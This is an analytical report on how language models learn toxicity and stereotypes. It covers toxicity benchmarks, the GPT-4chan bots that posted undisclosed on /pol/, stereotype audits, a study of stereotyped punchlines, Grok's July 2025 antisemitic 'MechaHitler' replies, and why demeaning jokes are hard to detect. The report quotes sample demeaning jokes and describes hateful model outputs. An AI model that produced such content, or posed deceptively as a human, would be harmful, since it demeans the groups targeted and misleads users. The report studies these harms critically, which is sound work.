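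Someone who asks a model for one sentence mostly cares about the rate per output, but a company that answers millions of requests has to consider how often a rare output will recur, because one with a 1-in-10,000 chance will appear about 100 times in every million responses.

For 327 prompts, every model, including those the researchers had tried to detoxify, produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 for toxicity. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. Others looked innocent but ended with an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". One would expect toxic continuations of such phrases from a program that predicts how people usually finish them.

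Gehman and colleagues found the most direct evidence that training data matter when they trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents, using toxic documents for one version and non-toxic documents for another. Without any prompt, the original GPT-2 had a 33% chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 attempts. Further training on toxic documents raised this to 93%, while non-toxic documents cut it to 9%. After harmless prompts, however, the version trained on non-toxic documents still had a 23% chance, compared with 48% for the original.

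Welbl and colleagues instead trained one model on all of C4 and others on versions from which they had removed documents with high Perspective toxicity scores. The toxicity probability after harmless prompts was 44% with the full corpus and 17% with the strictest filter. This supports the same conclusion, although the strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents, so that model also had much less text to learn from.

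They also found that the benchmark's twenty-token continuations can be too short to judge for toxicity, and that cutting one off in the middle of a word can leave a fragment that looks like a vulgar word. The original tests also used models without the post-training that turns a model into a chatbot. Their scores are now mainly of historical interest and are a poor guide to how often a current chatbot is abusive.

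### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, showed how closely a language model could imitate one forum. He had further trained GPT-J, a freely available model, on the collection of 134.5 million /pol/ posts. He named the result GPT-4chan, and The Gradient (2022) quotes him as saying that it "was good, in a terrible sense". The model reproduced the board's racism, antisemitism and misogyny, as well as its trolling and general distrust.

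Kilcher then let bots running GPT-4chan post on /pol/ without saying that they were bots. In one day they wrote about 15,000 replies, more than 10% of all the posts on the board, according to The Next Web. They had written over 30,000 by the time he stopped them. Users were confused at first, but the number of posts soon convinced many that a bot was responsible. The hateful content would not have given the bots away, since hateful posts were normal on the board.

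Kilcher also published the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The model's documentation strongly advised against using it in the real world without strict limits. Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled the download, but by then people had downloaded the model over 1,400 times, and some were sharing copies elsewhere.

Many AI researchers were appalled. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, said that no research ethics board would approve the experiment. Others objected that anyone could now use the model for harassment. Kilcher called the project a prank and said that users of /pol/ expected both bots and foul language. He asked critics for a concrete example of harm, or even a likely harm that people couldn't cause with existing models.

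The Gradient, whose writer was among the critics, replied that a ready-made model saves work for anyone who wants a hate speech bot. The writer also thought it absurd to use a lack of documented harm as a defence only days after the release. Hundreds of researchers later signed a statement condemning the deployment, while accepting that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it. Dustin Tran of Google Brain also opposed the unrestricted deployment, but thought a mass letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", as Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* reports.

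The critics had the better case on the deployment, because Kilcher experimented on people without their consent. The harm from releasing the model is harder to judge, because download counts don't show what people used it for, and someone with the right skills could have trained a similar model from the same public data.

Kilcher also pointed out that GPT-4chan slightly beat GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. This is weak evidence that training on /pol/ makes a model more truthful. According to The Gradient, all the models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice questions, so a model could improve its score by forgetting some misconceptions and answering more randomly.

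### Stereotypes in newer models

Toxic text can also teach a model stereotypes. Trhlik and colleagues trained small models on BabyLM with and without its toxic sentences, and measured how often each model preferred a stereotypical sentence to one that contradicted the stereotype. Removing the toxic sentences significantly reduced this bias. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences didn't reduce it nearly as much, so the smaller corpus can't explain the result. The models were trained to fill in missing words and were much smaller than those behind chatbots, but running such an experiment on a large model would be extremely expensive.

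Post-training now discourages the open abuse that GPT-2 and GPT-3 produced, but some researchers still test for it by asking directly. For *The Safety Divide*, the Anti-Defamation League gave 17 openly downloadable models ten prompts about antisemitic or dangerous subjects, ten times each. When the prompt asked for Holocaust denial, 14% of the responses contained harmful content. None of the models refused a prompt about a conspiracy theory concerning Jews.

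These results are hard to interpret. A model could debunk the conspiracy theory instead of refusing, which might be more useful. The scoring also relied heavily on keywords such as "racist" and "kill", which can appear in a reply that condemns racism. The researchers checked some responses by hand, but the League describes the study as exploratory. The study measured what models would write on request more than what they had learned.

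A refusal can also conceal what a model has learned. Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can You Tell if Your Large Language Model Could Be a…*, avoided this problem by studying the probabilities inside five open models. They used hateful sentences with the group's name removed, such as one claiming that some group controls the world, and calculated how strongly each model associated the remaining words with "Jews", "Muslims", "women" and other groups.

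Jews were among the three groups with the highest scores in four of the five models. Newer versions were not always less biased. Google's Gemma 2 had much stronger antisemitic and anti-Muslim associations than the original Gemma, although Meta's Llama 3 was the least biased of the five overall. All five models date from 2023 or 2024.

The method can't easily separate prejudice from knowledge about prejudice. To show that it worked, the researchers tested the word "Holocaust" and found that it was associated with Jews. A model trained on histories of antisemitism will likewise connect Jews with the claim that they control the world, because antisemites believe it. A high score shows that the model has learned the association, but it doesn't show that the model will treat Jews worse.

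Gal Gutman and Michael Gilead looked for stereotypes in ordinary writing by GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Their study appeared in *American Psychologist* in 2026. According to The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says*, the model invented 252 Jewish and non-Jewish Americans and wrote a short biography of each. The researchers removed the names and all references to religion, then asked 378 people and two language models to rate the characters.

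The Jewish characters came across as more intelligent, confident and efficient, but less friendly, warm and likable. This matches an old stereotype of Jews as capable but cold. Each biography can be inoffensive on its own, so a toxicity classifier that scored them one at a time would probably miss the pattern. The findings also held for models from DeepSeek and Mistral.

A later step in the study is less convincing. The researchers said they were studying prejudice and asked several models which social groups people associate with the traits of certain fictional antiheroes. All the models named Jews, but the question invited them to name a stereotype.

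Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) conducted the broadest recent audit, *StereoTales*. They had 23 leading models write more than 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave one fact about the main character, such as a low income or a religion, and left the model to invent the rest. The researchers then looked for pairs of traits that appeared together at least twice as often as they would by chance.

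All 23 models tended to put non-binary characters in artistic jobs and characters with little education in manual ones. In 12 models, characters who worked in business, finance or law were disproportionately Jewish. A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom judged 784 of the associations and rated 118 as harmful. Even the least biased models produced 20 to 30 harmful associations each.

Some of the harmful associations are true. People with low incomes do have less education on average, but the panel was judging whether repeating the pattern would reinforce an unfair stereotype. British raters may miss what is offensive in Hindi or Arabic. Developers have released newer models since the study came out in May 2026.

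Le Jeune and colleagues suspect that pretraining is the root cause, because models from different companies share many of the same associations. This is plausible but unproven, since the companies may also use similar post-training. Later choices clearly matter too. Two models from the same company differed sharply, with GPT-5.4 making about 60% of its main characters women and GPT-5 Mini making about 60% of them men.

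The harmful associations also varied with the language of the prompt and often concerned groups that face prejudice where people speak that language. This fits the Bayesian account, because the language of a prompt is strong evidence about which community's writing the model should imitate. When the researchers asked the models to rate the associations, every model rated some from its own stories as harmful.

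## What happens when a model is told to be funny?

A request for a joke is evidence about the kind of text a language model should produce, much as the word "kek" is evidence that a passage comes from /pol/. Joke forums mix puns with demeaning jokes, so a model might use more stereotypes when asked to be funny than when asked for a summary. Post-training counters this with mixed success.

### Ten thousand unfinished jokes

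Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Undermines Safety*, gave six models the openings of 10,000 jokes from the Reddit forum r/Jokes and asked for punchlines. They wanted openings that were harmless in themselves but gave a model the chance to write something harmful:

1. A classifier picked out the stereotypical jokes from a collection of about 540,000.
2. The researchers removed the punchlines, leaving only the setups.
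3. The same classifier discarded any setup that was stereotypical by itself, and the researchers sampled 10,000 of the rest.

Any stereotype in a finished joke should therefore have come from the model's punchline. In one example, a small model's pun on "bar", meaning both a standard and a pub, relied on the stereotype of the drunken Irishman.

The six models were three sizes of OLMo 2, one version of Llama 3.1 and two models from the French company Mistral. All are openly downloadable, date from 2024 or early 2025, and are small compared with leading chatbots. Each model was told to make "the whole thing funny" in fewer than 50 words, and wrote five punchlines per setup.

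The researchers then repeated the task with a persona, telling the model to speak exactly like one of 50 famous comedians, including Richard Pryor, Joan Rivers, Dick Van Dyke and Harpo Marx. Together, the two versions produced about 15 million jokes.

The jokes were too numerous for people to read, so programs scored them. Specialised classifiers labelled each joke as stereotypical or not and as toxic or not. Separately, a large general-purpose language model rated the jokes on three-point scales for stereotyping, toxicity and humour.

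| Share of jokes, averaged over six models | Plain request | Comedian persona |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical, according to the classifier | 54.9% | 59.1% |
| Stereotypical, according to the language model | 57.8% | 58.7% |
| Toxic, according to the classifier | 70.9% | 75.8% |
| Toxic, according to the language model | 34.6% | 39.3% |

Personas made the jokes somewhat more toxic by both measures. Their effect on stereotypes is less certain. Stereotyping rose by about four percentage points according to the classifier but by less than one according to the language model's ratings, which were lower for the middle-sized OLMo model when it used personas. Some of the comedians were known for offensive material, so a model could produce more of it just by imitating them well. Results for each comedian would help show whether this happened, but Dogra and colleagues report only averages.

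The absolute figures are much less reliable. The classifier labelled twice as many jokes toxic as the language model did, so their labels must have differed on more than a third of the jokes. Because the researchers didn't ask people to check a sample, it is unclear which measure was more accurate. The two measures of stereotyping gave similar totals, but they could still have flagged different jokes.

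The setups also came only from jokes whose original punchlines were stereotypical. This was a sensible way to test whether models would produce a stereotype when the setup invited one. But the 55% figure doesn't measure how often these models stereotype people when asked for a joke, because most jokes don't start from a setup that a classifier has selected for risk.

The main experiment also had no serious version of the task. Both the plain request and the persona request asked for something funny, so comparing them shows the effect of adding a comedian's persona but can't show whether asking for humour has an effect of its own.

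### Harmful jokes and humour scores

The study's more distinctive claim is that harmful jokes score higher for humour. To measure humour, Dogra and colleagues trained a program to predict how many upvotes a joke would get on r/Jokes. For each setup, they kept the punchline with the highest predicted score, as a developer looking for the funniest output might, and compared the selected punchlines.

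The average humour score rose by about 7%, from 0.834 for winning jokes without a stereotype to 0.869 for those with a subtle one and 0.891 for those with a strong one. It also rose by about 7% from non-toxic to severely toxic jokes. The paper's abstract reports gains of 10% to 21%, but these are the largest gains in individual models. The largest of these gains came from Mistral Small, whose mildly toxic jokes scored 20% higher than its non-toxic ones. Its severely toxic jokes scored only 4% higher.

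Even 7% is hard to interpret, because the score is the logarithm of the number of upvotes plus one. An increase of 0.057 in the score means roughly 6% more votes if the logarithm is natural, or 14% more if it is base 10. The scorer is also imprecise. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 with real votes, so they accounted for only about a quarter of the variation.

A more serious problem is that the scorer learned from Reddit's voters. If they liked stereotypical jokes, it would have learned to reward stereotypes, whatever anybody else finds funny. Dogra and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. To guard against it, they also used the general-purpose language model's humour ratings:

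| Kind of joke | Share rated "hilarious" |
|---|---|
| No stereotype | 68.7% |
| Subtle stereotype | 67.9% |
| Strong stereotype | 80.9% |
| Not toxic | 62.1% |
| Mildly toxic | 90.5% |
| Severely toxic | 83.0% |

These ratings support a link between humour and both toxicity and strong stereotypes, but not subtle stereotypes. However, the model rated most jokes as hilarious, which makes its ratings a poor measure of humour. The overall correlations were also weak, at about 0.10 between humour and stereotyping and 0.21 between humour and toxicity. The same model supplied all three ratings, so a general tendency to choose high or low labels would make them correlate.

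Dogra and colleagues argue that the stereotype itself raises the humour score, because the models wrote several punchlines for the same setup. Comparing punchlines within a setup would be a good test of this, but the averages above use only the winning punchline from each setup. They therefore compare stereotypical winners from some setups with harmless winners from others. The stereotypical winners may score higher because the setups that invite stereotypes also happen to be better starting points for jokes.

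The results for one model, the middle-sized OLMo, also complicate the claim. Jokes with gender stereotypes had the highest average humour score (0.780). Jokes with religious stereotypes scored 0.747, almost the same as jokes that mentioned a group without stereotyping it (0.746). Jokes with racial stereotypes scored 0.612, lower than jokes that mentioned no group at all (0.669). For this model at least, mentioning a group seems to matter as much as stereotyping it.

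The practical worry is what Dogra and colleagues call a bias amplification loop. Suppose a developer generates many jokes, keeps those with the highest humour scores and trains the next model on them. If the scorer favours stereotypes even slightly, the surviving jokes will contain more stereotypes than the original set, and so will the new model's jokes. Repeating the cycle would compound the effect. Dogra and colleagues show that the scorers they tested do favour stereotypes, but they didn't train a model on the scores, so the loop remains a prediction.

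### What people found funny

For a test outside Reddit, Dogra and colleagues reused data from a 2024 study in which three models turned serious headlines into satirical ones, which allowed a comparison with serious text that the main experiment lacks. A language model classified 7 of 82 headlines as stereotypical before GPT-3.5 rewrote them and 15 afterwards. For GPT-4 the number rose from 8 to 13 of 94, and for a Mistral model from 9 to 18 of 99. Rewriting the headlines as satire roughly doubled the share classified as stereotypical, although about four in five satirical headlines were still classified as free of stereotypes.

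The same language model was much less useful for detecting toxicity. It labelled about 82% of the serious headlines toxic, perhaps because so much news is about violence and scandal.

People in the 2024 study had also judged which satirical headlines were funny. The published percentages imply the following counts:

| Model that wrote the satire | Stereotypical, among headlines people found funny | Stereotypical, among the rest |
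|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9 of 44 (20%) | 6 of 38 (16%) |
| GPT-4 | 8 of 39 (21%) | 5 of 55 (9%) |
| Mistral | 8 of 34 (24%) | 10 of 65 (15%) |
| All three | 25 of 117 (21%) | 21 of 158 (13%) |

The gap is in the same direction for every model, which is some evidence that people as well as programs find stereotypical satire funnier. But the numbers are small, and if the headlines are treated as independent, chance alone would produce an overall gap at least this large about 8% of the time. Funny headlines were about as likely to be labelled toxic as the others (85% versus 84%).

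### Surprisal and uncertainty

According to incongruity theory, people laugh when a punchline violates the expectation set up before it. Researchers can use a language model to measure how unexpected a punchline is, based on the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens.

The surprisal of a token is the pretraining loss expressed in bits, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Suppose that a punchline has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the average is

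(1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2 bits.

A punchline whose tokens each had a probability of 0.25 would have the same average.

Uncertainty, also called entropy, measures how widely the model spreads its probability before it chooses a token. It is the average surprisal of all the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives four possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the uncertainty is

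0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

The uncertainty is 1.75 bits whichever token comes next, but the surprisal is 1 bit for the most likely token and 3 bits for each of the two least likely. So a setup can leave many endings possible and still be followed by a predictable one.

Dogra and colleagues expected stereotypical punchlines to have higher surprisal, because safety training should have made such text less likely. Surprisal did rise in the Llama and Mistral models, from 2.65 for jokes without stereotypes to 2.75 for those with strong ones, but in the OLMo models it fell from 2.83 to 2.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is common, the OLMo models found each token of a strongly stereotypical punchline about 7% more likely, on average, than a token of one without stereotypes. Over 20 tokens, that difference would make the whole punchline about four times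 as likely.

A stereotype's familiarity can make a punchline more predictable. If setups about women drivers often lead to the same kind of ending in the training text, the model learns to assign that kind of ending a higher probability. On this account, the punchline may surprise people by how it brings in a stereotype they already know.

However, the evidence that models learned this from jokes is weak. Surprisal fell steadily only in the largest OLMo model. In the smallest it fell and then partly recovered, and in the middle one it hardly changed. Dogra and colleagues also acknowledge that stereotypes may be predictable in any kind of writing, and they didn't measure surprisal in serious text. Toxicity showed no such effect, since toxic punchlines had higher surprisal than harmless ones in all six models.

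Uncertainty was higher for jokes with strong stereotypes (2.93) than for jokes with none (2.74). The researchers interpret this to mean that harmful content allows more possible punchlines. It is equally possible that open-ended setups give a model more room to use a stereotype.

### Asking for a joke without offence

The simplest remedy is to ask for a clean joke. Dogra and colleagues tried this by telling two of the models to "Complete the joke without being offensive".

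| Model | Stereotypical: usual request | Stereotypical: no offence | Toxic: usual request | Toxic: no offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 60.9% | 51.6% | 48.2% | 46.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 60.9% | 43.9% | 27.1% | 26.1% |

The instruction reduced stereotyping by about 9 percentage points in one model and 17 in the other, but hardly changed toxicity. Ministral's toxicity fell by one point, which is less than the unexplained difference between its 27% here and its 33% in the main experiment, as rated by the language model.

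The researchers suggest that for many setups the models are unlikely to produce a funny ending that isn't toxic. Their ratings count against this as a general rule, since 58% of the jokes that the language model rated hilarious were not toxic. There are also more ordinary explanations. The setups came from stereotypical jokes, small models often follow vague instructions badly, and a toxicity measure that reacts to a joke's subject would flag the joke however kindly the model treated that subject. The study didn't test an instruction that named the problem, such as "don't rely on stereotypes about any group", which might work better than one about offence.

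### Pictures made funnier

Asking a model to be funny can change which people it depicts as well as what it writes about them. Roger Saumure, a doctoral student at the Wharton School, noticed that when he asked ChatGPT for a funnier version of a picture of a white man driving a car, it produced an obese man in oversized glasses. He and two colleagues tested this systematically in *Humor as a window into generative AI bias* (2025), published in Scientific Reports.

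According to PsyPost's account of the study, two research assistants who didn't know the hypothesis each entered 150 prompts about everyday human activities. ChatGPT wrote a detailed description for each prompt, and the image generator DALL-E drew it. The assistants then asked for a funnier version of each picture, for a total of 600 images. The team recorded the race, gender, age, body weight and any visual impairment of the people shown.

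Older people, people with high body weight and people with impaired sight appeared more often in the funnier pictures. Racial and gender minorities appeared less often. Saumure had expected the opposite. He suggests that developers have worked hardest to prevent bias against the groups whose treatment causes public controversy, and have neglected others, such as fat or elderly people.

That explanation is plausible, but a fall in the number of women and minorities isn't necessarily an improvement. Women already appeared in only 9.8% of the original pictures. Counting who appears can't show whether a system that removes women when asked for comedy is avoiding jokes about them or treating men as the normal subject of a joke.

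None of the original pictures showed anyone with high body weight, so the share that did could not fall. Almost any request for more varied pictures might have raised it. Comparing the funnier pictures with ones the system had made more colourful or dramatic would show how much of the change was due to humour. The depictions are more informative than the counts, because the funnier pictures often exaggerated the traits, for example by making old people look frail.

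The changes seemed to come mainly from DALL-E rather than from ChatGPT's descriptions, so a developer who checked only the text passed between the two would have missed much of the problem. The study covered one system, and other image generators may behave differently.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly to people who tag it on the social network X. In July 2025 these replies became openly antisemitic. xAI blamed instructions about tone, which makes the episode relevant to humour even though most users weren't asking for jokes.

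On July 4 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over that weekend the company changed Grok's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. According to PolitiFact, the new instructions were to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that by the morning of July 8 users were complaining that Grok had shifted to the right.

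The worst posts appeared that day. Grok praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). It also called itself "MechaHitler", and some replies contained unprompted Nazi references. xAI suspended Grok's public replies that evening and began deleting posts. The company said it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025).

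xAI apologised on July 12 (late on July 11 in California) and gave a fuller explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. They stayed in force for 16 hours. xAI says it experimented with the instructions to find which were responsible, and identified three:

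- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend politically correct people.
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and not repeat what the post already contained.

xAI said these lines led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread. The Blaze reported that the old instructions also allowed Grok to "be humorous" when appropriate, but xAI did not list that line among the causes.

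The explanation is plausible, because a hateful thread makes a hateful continuation more likely, and an instruction to match the thread's tone works against any post-training that discourages hateful replies. Anyone who wanted an extreme reply only had to write an extreme post and tag the bot. Musk made a similar point on July 9, when he said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

But xAI's explanation is incomplete. Poland complained to the European Commission about antisemitic replies that had come to light at the weekend, according to Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. The update that xAI blames went live only late on Monday. The weekend's change to the system prompt may have contributed to the earlier replies, or something else may have caused them.

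Outsiders also doubted that instructions this mild could have such a large effect. A researcher quoted in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* thought a change in training was a more likely cause. Before xAI's apology, the blogger thezvi wrote in *No, Grok, No* that the "politically incorrect" line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The blogger also warned that screenshots can mislead, because users can hide instructions to Grok in their messages and because people shared the most shocking replies.

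Early reports said that Grok's private chat had not changed in the same way. This favours xAI's account, since the old instructions affected only the public bot, though xAI could also have been using a differently trained model for the public bot. The most likely explanation is that the instructions brought out behaviour the model had already learned, and that its post-training was too weak to stop it. According to Maginative, Musk conceded on July 12 that changing the system prompt wasn't enough, because of "garbage" in the underlying model.

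xAI removed the old instructions, rebuilt the system around them and published the new system prompt. It also deleted the permission to be politically incorrect from the instructions for Grok 3, the model then in use. But Grok 4, which it released on July 9, had a similar permission for well-supported claims, The Decoder reported.

The new model, Grok 4, soon repeated the joke. It had no surname, so when asked for one it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison (2025) noted on July 15 that xAI had then instructed it not to base its answers on what earlier versions of Grok had said. The offensive posts had become part of the web text that a later model processed, in this case through search rather than training.

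On July 9 a court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting President Erdogan, modern Turkey's founder Atatürk and religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that the order covered about 50 posts and made Turkey the first country to censor Grok. In September a Turkish court ordered a block on Grok's entire X account, though the account was still accessible when Nazli reported the ruling in *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* (2025).

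Poland also acted on July 9, after Grok insulted Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk, and posted antisemitic material. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the minister for digital affairs, wrote to the European Commission asking it to investigate X under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. He also warned that Poland could ban X, according to PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model*. A Commission spokesman said that it took the letter extremely seriously and that the Act required X to assess and reduce such risks, according to Anadolu Agency's *DOSYA* (2026).

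## Why is a demeaning joke hard for a machine to recognise?

A demeaning joke can leave its insult unstated, as the driving-school joke about women and garage doors does. A program that looks for abuse then has to infer the belief behind the joke from the words and from knowledge of the world.

### Two scripts in one text

The linguist Victor Raskin gave an influential account of how jokes do this in *Semantic Theory of Humor* (1985). It relies on the idea of a script, which *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026), a paper on writing cartoon captions with language models, defines as "a bundle of knowledge or expectations about a particular situation". A visit to the doctor is one example. Krikmann (2006), in *Contemporary Linguistic Theories of Humour*, sets out Raskin's main hypothesis, that a text carries a joke if it meets two conditions:

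1. The text is compatible, fully or in part, with two different scripts.
2. The two scripts are opposed, for example as real and unreal, expected and unexpected, or possible and impossible.

In Raskin's favourite example, a patient with a bronchial whisper asks whether the doctor is at home. The doctor's young and pretty wife whispers back that he isn't, and tells the patient to come right in. Whispering fits both a medical visit and a love affair, and the listener first assumes a medical visit. But inviting a patient in makes no sense when the doctor is out, so the listener searches for another script and finds the affair.

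Raskin tried to derive this interpretation from dictionary meanings by rule. According to Krikmann, the rules can raise the question of why the wife wants the patient to come in, but the only answer they can produce is that she has misunderstood why he came. A listener needs general knowledge and some trial and error to infer the affair. A modern language model has far more general knowledge than Raskin's dictionary, but it still has to apply the relevant knowledge to the joke.

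In 1991 Raskin and Salvatore Attardo extended the theory to describe a joke by six features: its script opposition, the playful logic that connects the scripts, the situation, the target, the format and the wording. Because the target is a separate feature, a joke teller can keep everything else and aim the joke at somebody new. The psychologist Willibald Ruch and colleagues tested this scheme by asking 534 people how similar pairs of jokes were. As the theory predicted, people found jokes most alike when they differed only in wording, then only in format, then only in target. The other three features didn't follow the predicted order.

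Oring (2019), in *Oppositions, overlaps, and ontologies*, objects that the theory doesn't adequately define opposition or overlap, and that a text can have both without being a joke. Aharoni, in *The Two Scripts Theory*, argues that most jokes fit the formula only when forced. These are good reasons not to build a joke detector directly on the theory, but it is still useful for describing what a demeaning joke leaves unsaid.

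### A clever Upper Egyptian and Superman

For *Harm or Humor*, Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 written jokes in English and Arabic, as well as memes and videos, and seven volunteers labelled each item safe or harmful. One of the Arabic jokes is a riddle about what a clever Upper Egyptian and Superman have in common, and the answer is that both are fictional characters. Upper Egypt is the south of the country, and Egyptian jokes have long portrayed its people as slow-witted. The dataset classes the harm as implicit because the joke contains no rude word or direct insult.

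A listener might understand it in four steps:

1. The setup puts a clever person next to a hero, which suggests that the answer will be a compliment.
2. The punchline calls both of them fictional. This is true of Superman but can't literally be true of a living person.
3. The listener resolves the contradiction by taking "a clever Upper Egyptian" to mean a kind of person who doesn't exist.
4. If there are no clever Upper Egyptians, then all Upper Egyptians are stupid.

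The last step is almost pure logic. Let U(x) mean that x is an Upper Egyptian and C(x) that x is clever. Then "no clever Upper Egyptian exists" is equivalent to "every Upper Egyptian is not clever":

¬∃x (U(x) ∧ C(x)) ⇔ ∀x (U(x) → ¬C(x))

A program could in principle reach this conclusion without knowing the stereotype, but it would first have to interpret "fictional" as a claim about a whole group. People do this easily because they already know how such jokes portray Upper Egyptians.

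To judge the joke, a detector needs to know four things:

- Upper Egyptians are a real group of people.
- A common stereotype holds that they are stupid. Krikmann lists stupidity among the most universal themes of ethnic jokes, but the group that gets this role varies from country to country, so a model that knows American jokes about Poles may still miss this one.
- The joke relies on the stereotype, and doesn't just mention the group.
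- The teller either endorses the stereotype or doesn't.

A detector can work out the first three from the text and general knowledge. The fourth often depends on who is speaking and why, which may not be clear from the text.

Changing a few words can change whether the joke is demeaning. If "an honest politician" replaces the clever Upper Egyptian, the joke keeps its format and logic but implies that all politicians are dishonest. Most people would call that ordinary satire, because politicians hold power and their profession isn't a protected trait like ethnicity or religion. With "an affordable flat in London", the joke has no human target, and with "a stupid Upper Egyptian", it denies the stereotype.

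A detector that has learned to associate the format with harm will wrongly flag all three new versions. One that has learned to associate the words "Upper Egyptian" with harm will wrongly flag the last version, and perhaps a news report about the Upper Egyptian sugar cane harvest.

### When the words mislead

Some jokes use violent or racist language to attack racists. Giora (1991) reproduces one about the party of Meir Kahane, an Israeli politician who wanted to expel Arabs. In the joke, applicants must kill two Arabs and a cat to join the party. One applicant asks, "Why a cat?" and is told he has passed, because he objected only to killing the cat. The joke attacks the party's racism, but it is reasonable for a classifier to treat a sentence about killing Arabs as a warning sign.

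Racists also use irony. In *Latent Hatred*, a study of indirect hate speech, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) cite a tweet that expressed mock horror that Disney would be "forced into hiring Americans". They interpret the tweet as an attack on non-white employees because it was associated with a hate group. From another account, the same words might be a complaint about outsourcing.

Quotation poses a similar problem. A newspaper might print the whole Superman joke while reporting that a minister had apologised for telling it, and a textbook might print it as an example of prejudice. Only the surrounding text shows that the writer doesn't endorse the joke, and a program that scores one sentence at a time ignores it. A program that reads the whole article could still go wrong if it mostly counts suspicious words, since an article about racism contains many. ElSherief and colleagues found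 that their classifier tended to mistake discussions of diversity for "white grievance", the claim that white people are the real victims of racism.

A self-mocking joke may be worded exactly like a demeaning one. An Upper Egyptian could tell the Superman joke to make fun of people who believe the stereotype. According to Krikmann, Raskin observed that both Jews and non-Jews tell jokes about Jewish cunning and stinginess. Some themes do offer a clue to the teller, since jokes about pogroms tend to come from Jews and jokes about Jewish cowardice from antisemites. But when both groups tell the same joke, the text alone doesn't show who is speaking. Reclaimed slurs raise the same difficulty.

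Coded terms hide the target of a joke. Antisemites put triple brackets around a name or pronoun to mark somebody as Jewish, and the hashtag #WPWW stands for "white pride world wide". A classifier that has not learned these codes may treat them as odd punctuation or a meaningless string of letters. Developers can add known codes to a list, but users can then invent new ones.

A meme can be harmful even if neither its picture nor its caption is. For example, a photograph of a dented garage door and the caption "My wife's home" are each harmless alone, but together they make roughly the same joke as the driving school's offer. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on visual humour, cites the Hateful Memes Challenge of 2020 as evidence that a classifier can't reliably catch this kind of hate from the image or the text alone. A detector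 has to consider both and work out why somebody put them together.

### Writing down what a joke implies

Researchers have asked people to write down what a post implies but does not state. In *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) devised a form with seven fields, which crowd workers filled in for 44,671 online posts. The paper illustrates this with the remark "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", which implies that female candidates are less qualified.

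The table shows the form filled in for two jokes. The first is a post from the dataset, whose writer can't pronounce Korean artists' names and makes a pun on hangul, the Korean alphabet. The second, the Superman joke, isn't in the dataset, so its answers are only a suggestion.

| Field | Pun on hangul | Superman joke |
|---|---|---|
| Is the post offensive? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the author intend to offend? | No | Probably |
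| Is it lewd? | No | No |
| Does it target a group? | Yes | Yes |
| Which group? | Korean people | Upper Egyptians |
| What does it imply about them? | They have weird names | They are stupid |
| Does the author belong to the group? | No | Maybe |

Three workers filled in the form for each post. They agreed 76% of the time on whether a post was offensive. They agreed 94% of the time on whether the author belonged to the group, but mainly because they nearly always answered no. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.17 for that question. All the workers came from the United States and Canada, so few of them could have supplied the stereotype behind the Superman joke.

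Sap and colleagues then trained GPT-2 to complete the form. It was fairly good at recognising offensive posts but often gave a generic stereotype instead of the one the post relied on. In one post, a teacher tells a Black pupil that he has disgraced his race by missing the bin with a paper ball. The workers explained that the joke relies on the stereotype that Black people are good at basketball. GPT-2 instead produced an insult based on the word "trash" in the post.

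The choice of posts may also teach a classifier shortcuts. Nearly a third of them, 13,934, came from three Reddit forums for dark, mean or offensive jokes. ElSherief and colleagues point out that 31% of the posts are questions leading up to a mean joke. A classifier trained on so many mean riddles could learn to treat any riddle as suspicious and wrongly flag the one about the honest politician.

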